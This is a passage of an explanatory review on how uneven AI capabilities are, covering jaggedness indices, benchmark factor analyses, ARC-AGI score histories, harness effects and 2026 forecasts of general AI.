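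### Does the credit belong to the tool?

When an agent wins by running XGBoost or TabFM, whether to credit the language model depends on the claim being made. A claim about what the model has learned to do by itself should be tested without tools, just as a person's mental arithmetic should be tested without a calculator. The results of the whole system matter more for a claim about which work can be automated, since an accountant who uses a calculator can still do the accounts.

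Fu and colleagues attribute 317 points of the 511-point Elo gap between the coding agent and TabFM-Auto to TabFM, and the other 194 to the search for a better pipeline. The 317 points are only a rough measure of the tool's value, because they come from comparing TabFM without an agent to an agent without TabFM. The 194 points are a cleaner measure of the search's value, because both sides use TabFM. A gap of that size means TabFM-Auto would beat plain TabFM in about 75% of comparisons. Pipelines from another version of TabFM-Auto, which used Claude Opus 5, also improved three other tabular foundation models by 89 to 143 points without further search, so the language models had contributed something useful beyond calling the tool.

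That isn't true of every system. AutoGluon, which uses no language model, matched the coding agent, and Xu and colleagues cite a study of time-series forecasters in which removing the language model left accuracy unchanged or improved it.

The calculator comparison also shows a limit of better tools, because a calculator gives the right answer to whatever sum its user enters, but the user still has to choose the sum. In data science, that choice includes rejecting the loss column and deciding whether to hold out whole hospitals. A stronger predictor would still exploit a leaked column, as XGBoost does.

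## Measuring how uneven AI capabilities are

A language model has uneven abilities if it can't predict well from a wide table but can write a program that does. Researchers have tried to measure such unevenness across many kinds of task, and their results seem to conflict. AI models have striking strengths and weaknesses compared with people, but a model that does better than other models on one test usually does better on the others too.

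### The experiment behind the "jagged frontier"

The term comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing good prompts. GPT-4 was the most capable model available at the time.

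About half of the consultants, 385, worked on 18 small tasks involved in launching a new shoe, such as brainstorming ideas and drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Their answers were also better, by more than 40% according to the 2023 working paper and by about 32% according to the later journal version.

The other 373 had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but interview notes contained details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% with GPT-4 and 60% with GPT-4 and the introduction. On average, AI lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points. Graders who didn't know the right answer still found the AI users' recommendations more coherent and persuasive.

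The experiment shows that skilled people can fail to notice where an AI model is weak. It can't show how common such weaknesses are, because the researchers used only one task of this kind and revised it until GPT-4 struggled with it. The experiment also tested a model from 2023. The journal version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* notes that any task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, later gave the example of hard mathematics in *The Shape of AI*, saying it was famously outside the frontier until recently.

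### An index of jaggedness

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way to express unevenness as one number. The first step is to compare the model with people on each task *i*:

*z*ᵢ = (model's score − people's average score) / standard deviation of people's scores

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread, so a *z* of 2 means that the model is two such spreads above the average person. Values beyond a limit, such as 3 or −3, count as 3 or −3. Otherwise one vastly superhuman result could swamp everything else. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the *z* values across the *N* tasks:

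*J* = √( Σ (*z*ᵢ − average *z*)² / *N* )

The index measures how much a model's performance relative to people varies across tasks, not its average level. A model that is equally far above people on every task has an index of 0, and so does one that is equally far below them.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the calculation with two tasks: AIME, an American mathematics contest with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

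| | People's average (standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 score | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 64.2% (22.8) | 41% | 75% |
| *z* on AIME | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| *z* on ARC-AGI-1 | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Jaggedness index | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two *z* values. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that is (1.99 + 1.02)/2, or about 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro improved on both tasks but much more on the puzzles, so its profile is smoother.

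People's abilities are uneven too, so they offer a rough comparison. If people's scores on two tests followed bell curves and had a correlation of 0.5, their average index would be 0.40. About 7% of people would exceed 0.91, and 0.3% would exceed 1.50.

#### The choice of tasks

The index depends heavily on which tasks go into it. If the profile of Gemini 2.5 Pro contained four mathematics tests with a *z* of 1.99 and one puzzle test, its index would fall from 1.50 to 1.20, even though the model would be no better at puzzles. With nine mathematics tests and one puzzle test, the index would be 0.90, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's in the original example.

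There is no agreed list of tasks for measuring how uneven AI capabilities are. Morris and colleagues discuss three kinds of list. Psychologists' lists of mental abilities have a manageable 10 to 20 broad categories, but it is unclear whether those categories predict how useful an AI model is. Lists of practical skills are easier to interpret but can be huge, and one European list has about 14,000 entries. The third kind consists of tasks people already use AI for, though these change as the models do.

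#### The choice of people

The comparison group matters as much. The example already compares Gemini with two groups, experts for mathematics and people in general for the puzzles. Each of the last two rows below replaces one of these groups with an invented one.

| Comparison group | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original example | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary adults on AIME (average 1, standard deviation 1) | 2.01 | 1.26 |
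| Practised puzzle solvers on ARC-AGI-1 (average 95%, standard deviation 5) | 2.49 | 2.64 |

In the last row, Gemini seems to become more uneven from one version to the next, even though its puzzle score nearly doubled. Both puzzle scores are so far below 95% that they count as −3, so only the small gain in mathematics affects the index.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a profile of ten mental faculties that avoids the arbitrary limit by recording, for each faculty, the percentage of a human sample that the AI system outperforms. If people's scores follow a bell curve, Gemini 2.5 Pro would outperform about 98% of the mathematics group and 15% of the puzzle group. But this scale also has a ceiling, because a system that narrowly beats everyone gets the same 100% as one that beats them by a wide margin.

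Morris and colleagues offer the Gemini figures only as an illustration and leave measuring real models to future research. They focus on models without tools, but note that a system with tools may have a quite different profile.

### One dimension behind many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on different benchmarks. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means the models rank in the same order on both and around 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median was nearly as high for pairs from different fields, such as mathematics and coding, as for pairs from the same field.

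Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* took this further with principal component analysis, which summarises many columns of numbers with a few. The analysis starts from a table of scores with one row per model and one column per benchmark. It multiplies each score by a weight for that benchmark and adds up the results, which gives each model one number, the first component. The weights are set so that this number captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The second component does the same for the variation that remains.

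The first component captured about half of all the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it amounts to a general score for benchmark performance. In a set of 25 benchmarks with nothing in common, it would have captured only about 4%.

The second component was only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to tests of agentic tasks, such as office work and operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of video understanding, visual prediction and very hard mathematics. GPT-5 scored lowest on it, and the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness".

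#### One ability or many?

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but models still get better at all of them together because customers want them all and developers have the resources to work on them all.

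Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though not decisive.

One test would be to check whether the models that are best in general are also best at an unusual task that developers have not trained them for. Predicting from a table of unnamed columns without tools might be such a task. But the experiments on it mostly used a single version of Claude, so they can't show whether the skill rises with general capability.

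#### How much does the first dimension explain?

Other studies have found even larger shares than Epoch AI did. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, examined 19 models on five benchmarks, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used data on 156 models and ten benchmarks.

| Data | Share of variation on the first dimension |
|---|---|
| Krakauer, 19 models | 90% |
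| The same models, after removing the effect of release date | 77% |
| 156 models on ten benchmarks | 75% |
| Epoch AI, benchmarks created since 2023 | about 50% |
| People, on typical sets of mental tests | 40–60% |

The last row refers to the general factor that psychologists have found in human test scores since 1904. The larger first dimension for AI models doesn't show that they have more general intelligence than people, because the models in these studies range from weak early ones to much stronger later ones. Similarly, if a psychologist tested children aged 5 to 15 together, the older ones would do better at almost everything, and even shoe size would correlate with vocabulary. The scores would correlate much less among children of the same age.

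Correcting for this by removing the effect of release date lowered Krakauer's figure by 13 points. Krakauer also compared models from the same period on four of the benchmarks. The first dimension explained 92% of the variation for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% for those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. Models may be becoming more specialised, but the later group contained just four models, and with four benchmarks the share can never fall below 25%.

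### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one dimension explains so much, a single score per model can be a useful summary. The Epoch Capabilities Index provides one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which predicts each model's score on each benchmark as

score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* controls how steeply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. With *α* set to 1, a model scores 50% if its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 88% if its capability is two units higher, and 27% if it is one unit lower.

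A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the known scores. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can then be placed on the same scale, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. This helps because early models score zero on new benchmarks and new models get nearly everything right on old ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They found that the leading models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI has since extended the index to 41 benchmarks and changed its units.

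Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model. The index's prediction errors show some of what it misses. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

The index also doesn't show how much better one model is than another. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the distances between models depend on the assumed shape of the S-curve. Another curve might fit the scores equally well and give different distances. Benchmark designers also choose problems that separate the current models, so the tests change along with the capabilities they measure. The order of the models is more reliable, because it depends less on the choice of curve.

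### How models can rank alike and still be jagged

Language models can have only one to three underlying capabilities and still be jagged, as an invented example shows. The *ADELE technical blog*, from a team that builds AI evaluations, calls it inconsistent to believe both.

| | Science questions | Coding | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Model B | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Model C | 70 | 60 | 40 |
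| People's average | 40 | 40 | 70 |

Model C beats model B on every test, and B beats A. All the rank correlations are 1, and the first component explains 100% of the variation between the models. A model's other two scores can be worked out from its science score.

Yet every model is jagged compared with people. If the standard deviation among people is 20 points on each test, model C's *z* values are 1.5, 1 and −1.5, and its jaggedness index is 1.31, the same as for models A and B.

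The two methods give different answers because they subtract different averages. Principal component analysis subtracts the models' average, which removes any weakness that all the models share, while the jaggedness index subtracts the human average, which leaves that weakness in. A large general factor therefore shows that models resemble one another in their strengths and weaknesses, but it is no evidence that they resemble people.

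Adding people to the table would also change the first result. The average person does worse than model C at science and coding but much better at puzzles, which no single ranking can show.

### Four dimensions, with people included

A statistical model published in September 2026 extends the Epoch Capabilities Index from one score per AI model to four, each measuring a different ability. It also rates nine groups of people, from the average person to committees of experts. It weights the four abilities separately for each benchmark, so a coding test might depend mostly on one and a science exam on another. The four-ability version predicted scores left out of the calculation much better than a version with one ability did.

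The developers named the dimensions after the benchmarks that depend on them most. The comparison with people applies to the leading AI models of summer 2026.

| Dimension | Typical tests | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI-2 | probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | graduate-level science, hard mathematics | above every human group |
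| Agentic capabilities | long software and office tasks | about level with a skilled generalist, below committees of experts |
| Legacy question answering | older reading and general knowledge tests | below people, but not really tested |

The last result is an artefact, because nobody had run the leading models on the tests that define this dimension. Older models had often scored around 90% on them. The clearest remaining human lead was that of experts on abstract puzzles.

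These findings rest on very little data. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the average test-taker had about six. Many different sets of abilities could explain so few scores equally well, and repeated runs of the calculation at first produced different dimensions. The developers had to add two assumptions before the runs agreed:

- Some groups of people are at least as good as others at everything. For example, an expert is never worse than a skilled generalist on any of the four dimensions.
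- New releases in a family of AI models tend to improve on earlier ones, by more if more time has passed. The data can override this assumption, but not the one about people.

The first assumption is questionable in a study of uneven abilities because it rules out, for example, chemists being worse than generalists at abstract puzzles. Even with both assumptions, 4 of the 10 runs rated the human groups differently, though the best AI models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence in those runs. The broad pattern of superhuman science scores and weaker puzzle scores is therefore more reliable than any model's exact position relative to a human group.

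### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

All of these methods rely on benchmark scores. A low score on a "visual reasoning" test shows a weakness in visual reasoning only if the test measures visual reasoning, a property psychologists call construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) lists several ways AI benchmarks can fall short. Models may have seen the questions during training, some official answers are wrong, and rewording a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem can change the score considerably.

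Tests with different names can also measure the same ability. Kearns analysed results from a public leaderboard on 19 kinds of task. Scores on questions about a table of penguins and questions about the colours of objects had a correlation of 0.93, probably because both require looking up details in a list. The correlation between "Sports understanding" and "Web of lies", a logic puzzle, was only 0.11. If a profile includes several tests that measure the same ability, that ability counts several times, as in the example with nine mathematics tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* makes a similar point about its own large general factor, which may partly reflect overlapping benchmarks.

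The number of abilities an analysis finds can also depend on the scale. When Kearns used the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. That factor partly reflected model size, since larger models did better at most tasks. When Kearns converted the same scores before the analysis to a scale that allows for their S-shaped rise with capability, there were instead two factors of similar importance, which accounted for about 41% and 37%.

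Comparisons with people are also difficult because a test may measure different things in a person and in a machine. On one multiple-choice chemistry test, chemistry experts answered 43% of the questions correctly and the best AI model answered 81%. The test covers far more of the subject than any one chemist remembers, so it rewards breadth of recall, and the model's higher score doesn't mean it is better at doing chemistry. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) argues that benchmarks rarely specify which abilities each question requires, or how much of each, so a raw score reveals little about what a system can do.

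The benchmarks with the most weight in Epoch AI's first component mainly cover science, mathematics and coding, so even severe difficulty with wide tables would hardly affect a language model's general score. The *ADELE technical blog* proposes defining a set of abilities in advance instead of extracting them from existing benchmarks. This would make profiles easier to interpret, though someone would still have to choose the abilities.

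## Do weak spots count against forecasts of general AI?

Uneven abilities might seem a good reason to doubt that general AI is close. Starting from the gaps described so far, the argument would go like this:

1. Deep learning trails simpler methods in some domains.
2. Such gaps persist.
3. A gap in the method is a gap in the whole system.
4. General capability requires having no such gaps.
5. So forecasts that general capability will arrive soon are doubtful.

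Few people would defend every step of this argument, but each premise has some support. Deep learning does trail simpler methods in some domains, though in fewer than before, since pretrained networks now lead on most small and medium-sized tabular datasets. The other premises are more doubtful.

### Weak spots that disappeared

The AI researcher François Chollet started the ARC-AGI tests in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems unlike any it has seen. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids. The test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and none requires language or specialist knowledge. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the first version's private puzzles, although the human average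 in the jaggedness example above was only 64%. The third version consists of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal.

| Test | Launched | Early score | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | GPT-3, 0% (2020) | GPT-4o, 5% (2024); o3, 75.7% (December 2024); Claude Opus 4.8, 92.5% (mid-2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | best competition entry, 24% (November 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5, 37.6% (December 2025); Claude Opus 4.8, 72.1% (mid-2026) |
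| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.5% (March 2026) | Claude Opus 4.8, 1.5% (mid-2026); Claude Opus 5, 30.2% (by September); GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% (September) |

The early history comes from a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduced. Most of the later scores come from ARC Prize, which runs the tests, including its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Every leading system scored below 1% when the third version launched, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were still below 0.5% in May 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Four months later, the weak spot had largely gone.

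GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, also learned the games quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares it with about 500 members of the public. In the more favourable test setup, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to still need more trial and error than people even after it could finish the games.

A weak spot can close without much change elsewhere. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. But Astra and Sol tied at 61 points on a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, though Astra led Epoch AI's index.

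AI improved just as quickly at mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve problems from school competitions in 2024. They won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and by the autumn of 2026 AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark that extends to research-level problems. As late as July 2026, Rob Wiblin said in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that he was a little surprised AI hadn't achieved more in mathematics.

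### Weak spots that lasted

Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thought the most important remaining weakness was messy work, where goals are vague and feedback is slow. In the Vending-Bench 2 simulation, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. Within a year, the best models' final balances had risen from about $1,000 to about $10,000, but the benchmark's creators think a good human player could make over $60,000. Part of that gap doesn't reflect ability, because some newer models did worse after their developers trained them to avoid cut-throat tactics.

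The company Andon Labs also put AI in charge of two real businesses. A café in Stockholm started with $18,000 and had $2,000 left after two months. Its AI manager hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them. A shop in San Francisco went from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Many new cafés run by people fail too, and Andon Labs didn't run a matching café with a human manager, so the losses alone don't show how far AI is behind human managers.

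AA-Briefcase, a newer benchmark, simulates a month of office work with thousands of disorganised files. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable, fully completed a task only about 3% of the time. All these results predate GPT-6 Astra.

Other failures may have lasted longer. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that puzzling, unhumanlike errors have not gone away as models have improved. For example, researchers at Apple found in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse on sums with irrelevant details, such as one about picking kiwis that mentions five were smaller than average. Those models are now old, so the study is weak evidence about current ones. Mitchell also cites Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in late 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people and called the problem very fundamental.

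### Why both lists mislead

Tasks that can be turned into tests are overrepresented among the weak spots that AI has overcome. These tasks have clear rules and automatic scoring, which also make them easier to train for. Once a test is famous, developers have a reason to work on it.

The list of lasting weak spots has the opposite problem. When models master a test, its designers replace it with one that models fail. ARC Prize does this openly, and each version of ARC-AGI was hard for AI when it came out. A critic can therefore always point to a current benchmark with low scores, however quickly models master the old ones. AI may also master a task without anyone recording it.

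A fairer record comes from tasks that someone chose before knowing the results. Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), made ten predictions in January 2026. Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five easier tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. This was the position on 13 August:

| Area | Easier task | Harder task |
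|---|---|---|
| Video games | play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2: not yet |
| Organising | plan a child's birthday party: unclear | plan a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | make a coherent four-minute film: close | make a short film of festival standard: not yet |
| Game design | make a simple two-hour story game: probably done | make an excellent ten-hour one: not yet |
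| Mathematics | solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem: done | write a paper for a top journal: ambiguous |

Cotra judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than expected, with mathematics furthest ahead. So some weak spots lasted, but a forecaster would have done badly by assuming in January that they all would. Cotra acknowledges that the list is biased, because its tasks had to be easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

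The evidence contradicts the claim that gaps in AI capabilities generally persist. It is plausible that gaps close more slowly in messy, open-ended work, but this is hard to test. Wiblin points out that there is no common scale for comparing AI performance on messy and well-defined tasks, so nobody can say whether the difference is growing or shrinking.

### From method to system

A coding agent can run XGBoost, so a model's weakness in predicting from tables needn't affect the whole system. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on its harness, the software around the model.

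Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored up to 99.9% with another harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long histories. Since the model's weights were the same in both cases, most of its failures under the standard harness were due to limits on what it could remember.

More elaborate harnesses can also help, but they cost more to run. Chollet and colleagues describe one that raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

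Such software may solve the problem on the model's behalf. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use, but not a harness that someone built for the benchmark or that contains knowledge of its format. By that rule, Astra's 99.9% is a fair measure of the system, while the 62.7% is more useful for comparing models from different companies.

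A system can also get round a weakness in its underlying method by using another method. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic models, which represent objects and rules explicitly. Astra did something like this when it wrote notes in its own shorthand about where objects were and what each control did. Marcus (2026) took this as a vindication in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, but cautioned that nobody outside OpenAI knew how robust the ability was. The Decoder reports that Chollet also expects future AI to combine deep learning, for quick pattern recognition, with symbolic reasoning. If Marcus and Chollet are right, the weakness in pure deep learning was real, but a system built mainly on deep learning still overcame it.

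Tests of separate skills can also miss a failure to combine them. Cotra remarks that AI seems to have every skill needed to plan a child's party, yet there was no documented case of it planning one from start to finish.

### Three meanings of "general"

Whether general AI can have weak spots depends on what a forecaster means by "general".

| Meaning | The forecast comes true when | A weak spot counts against it if |
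|---|---|---|
| Best on average | AI beats people on average across many tasks | it covers enough tasks to pull the average down |
| Human level at everything | AI at least matches people on every task | people are better at the task |
| Able to build what it lacks | AI can acquire any missing skill by learning, programming or research | it prevents the AI from acquiring skills |

Suppose an AI system beats people by 20 points on 99 tasks and trails them by 60 points on one. Its average lead is 19.2 points, so the weak spot hardly affects a forecast about averages. Benchmark scores have a large general factor, so such averages are a reasonable summary of how models compare, even if they hide weaknesses the models share.

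One weak spot is enough to refute a forecast that AI will reach human-level performance on every task. Marcus sets a demanding standard of this kind. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage about ten tasks, and in September 2026 he knew of no AI that had managed any of them. But if deep learning loses to XGBoost on a table of 10,000 rows, that doesn't count against such a forecast, because people would do even worse.

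This standard is also a poor guide to how much AI can do before meeting it. Coey (2026) argues in *On Jaggedness* that by the time an uneven system's worst skill reaches the human level, its average will be far above it. Coey imagines an AI that could reproduce Einstein's 1905 discoveries from the knowledge available in 1904 but couldn't match the best human at selling business software. It wouldn't be general AI under the strict definition, yet it would transform science.

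Short timelines most often come from forecasts that AI will be able to build the abilities it lacks. Patel argues for such a forecast in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He calls GPT-6 a "narrow intelligence" that can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do his video editing. He still expects general AI soon, because narrow skill at AI research could produce better learning methods, which would improve performance on everything else. On this view, a lasting inability to do original AI research would be a serious objection to the forecast, but poor video editing is not.

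ARC Prize similarly defines general AI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, but requires the system to learn as efficiently as a human does. A system that needed a million examples to learn what a person learns from ten would not qualify, even if it eventually mastered every task.

There are early signs that AI can build tools to make up for what it lacks. In one ARC-AGI-3 setup that let it run code, Astra faced a maze with guards and moving patrols. It wrote a small program to find routes, then others to handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize did not call Astra general AI despite these tools and its high score, because the games have fixed rules and goals and the real world is much more open-ended.

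Much of the public dispute about whether general AI has arrived comes from these different definitions. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, says it has by Forrester's own criteria of learning, collaborating and building tools, though it calls the collaboration unreliable. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced on 6 September that general AI had arrived, Marcus objected that Huang hadn't defined it.

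### Toner's case for lasting unevenness

In an October 2025 talk, Helen Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, gave reasons to expect AI to stay uneven that have little to do with neural networks trailing other methods. One is that some tasks are much easier to check than others. The rest concern the conditions in which people work:

- Much of the context for a job isn't written down. A colleague at Toner's research centre at Georgetown University manages its finances through several awkward portals. Some of the guidance is out of date, so the colleague has to know whom to ask and stay on good terms with them. A programmer's code is easier to hand to a model, because it is already text.
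- Some settings have adversaries. A scientist's AI assistant works with people who want it to succeed, whereas a military system or a public website faces people who are trying to trick it.
- Some work is physical, including parts of jobs that look purely mental. An event planner may need to walk around a venue. Toner's husband, a chemist, often builds a part in a workshop, finds that it doesn't quite work and builds another.

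GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 does little to weaken this case, because the benchmark's games contain everything a player needs, have no human adversary who adapts to the player, and require no physical manipulation.

Toner says that AI could remain uneven and still eventually surpass people at most or all things, and that it could cause severe disruption before then. She doesn't conclude from the unevenness that progress will be slow. She argues that the order in which abilities arrive will matter, and that forecasters who extend a smooth curve to its endpoint tend to ignore that order.

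#### Could automated AI research fill the gaps?

Toner also gives the main reply, that once AI can do AI research, it can fix whatever it is bad at. She accepts that this may be right. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a version of this argument in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). He expects AI research to become fully automated in 2027, 2028 or 2029, with 2027 slightly more likely than not. He thinks limits such as AI's need for huge amounts of data will then "melt away relatively quickly".

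AI is already speeding up parts of this research. Patel cites an assessment by METR, an evaluation group whose staff spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as it had a year earlier, and that its use of AI probably caused most of the speedup.

How much further this goes depends partly on computer chips. Wiblin suggests that if a company replaced all its researchers with AI, a shortage of chips for experiments might limit the gain. Progress might be only twice as fast, or it might be 10 or 20 times faster.

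The reply is stronger against some of Toner's reasons than others. Better learning methods could help a model learn an office's unwritten rules from a few weeks of experience, if the office gives it access. They would help less with adversaries, who would also have better AI. Physical work would still need robots, and a better planning algorithm doesn't make a chemical reaction run faster. Automated research could therefore fill many gaps without filling them all at once.

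### Where forecasters stood in November 2026

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. As evidence, they cite their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, in which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. They still expect capabilities to improve quickly. They expect society to change more slowly, mainly because people and organisations take time to adapt, which would be true even if AI had no weak spots.

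Patel moved the other way, toward an earlier date. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's fast progress in mathematics was a major reason. He thinks AI research resembles the parts of mathematics that AI is best at, because researchers can measure whether a new method makes training more efficient.

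The philosopher Toby Ord objected that AI shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that the ability matters less in AI research, where companies care more about results than theory.

In the discussion with Kokotajlo on 27 November, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a 10–20% chance that AI would set off rapid, self-reinforcing improvement in software over the next three years without needing more chips. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he still expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

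Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives one of the shorter forecasts. He estimates a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development down, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

All of these people could accept that current AI is uneven, but Patel disagrees with Kapoor and colleagues about whether AI research is something AI does well or badly. METR's finding concerns well-defined tasks, and the rejected papers were open-ended research, so both results can be right. Nobody yet knows how much progress the well-defined part of AI research can produce on its own. Wiblin lists as a related uncertainty whether AI needs a brilliant researcher's insight to improve itself or whether a huge number of fast, merely competent researchers would be enough.

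### How much should a lasting gap change a forecast?

Even when a weak spot is relevant, how much it changes a forecast depends on how surprising that weak spot would be if general AI were near. The numbers below are only illustrative.

Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that general AI is near and that it isn't. The forecaster then learns that a certain gap has lasted another year. Because abilities may stay uneven until late in development, the chance of seeing this is 80% even if general AI is near. If it isn't near, the chance is 95%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it isn't near becomes

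(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5) ≈ 0.54

The forecast moves from 50% to about 54%. The gap was likely either way, so seeing it reveals little.

Several gaps are stronger evidence than one, but only if they are independent. Five independent gaps with these probabilities would raise the figure to about 70%. If all five had the same cause, such as poor memory, they would count for little more than one.

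A gap that closes can be more informative. In the same example, the gap has a 20% chance of closing if general AI is near and a 5% chance if it isn't, so seeing it close would raise the probability that general AI is near from 50% to 80%. This may help explain why forecasters reacted strongly to results in 2026. According to Pixel Magazine, Chollet said after Astra's success that progress was twice as fast as he had expected, and he brought his forecast of general AI forward. In 2026 Wiblin gave one reason to expect general AI later, which was AI's continued trouble with messy work, and five reasons to expect it sooner. By July his expected date had moved about a year closer.

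These numbers would be wrong for a test that developers had trained for directly, since a system could pass it in either case. How much an observation shifts a forecast depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, so it has to be far more likely in one case than in the other to shift the forecast much.

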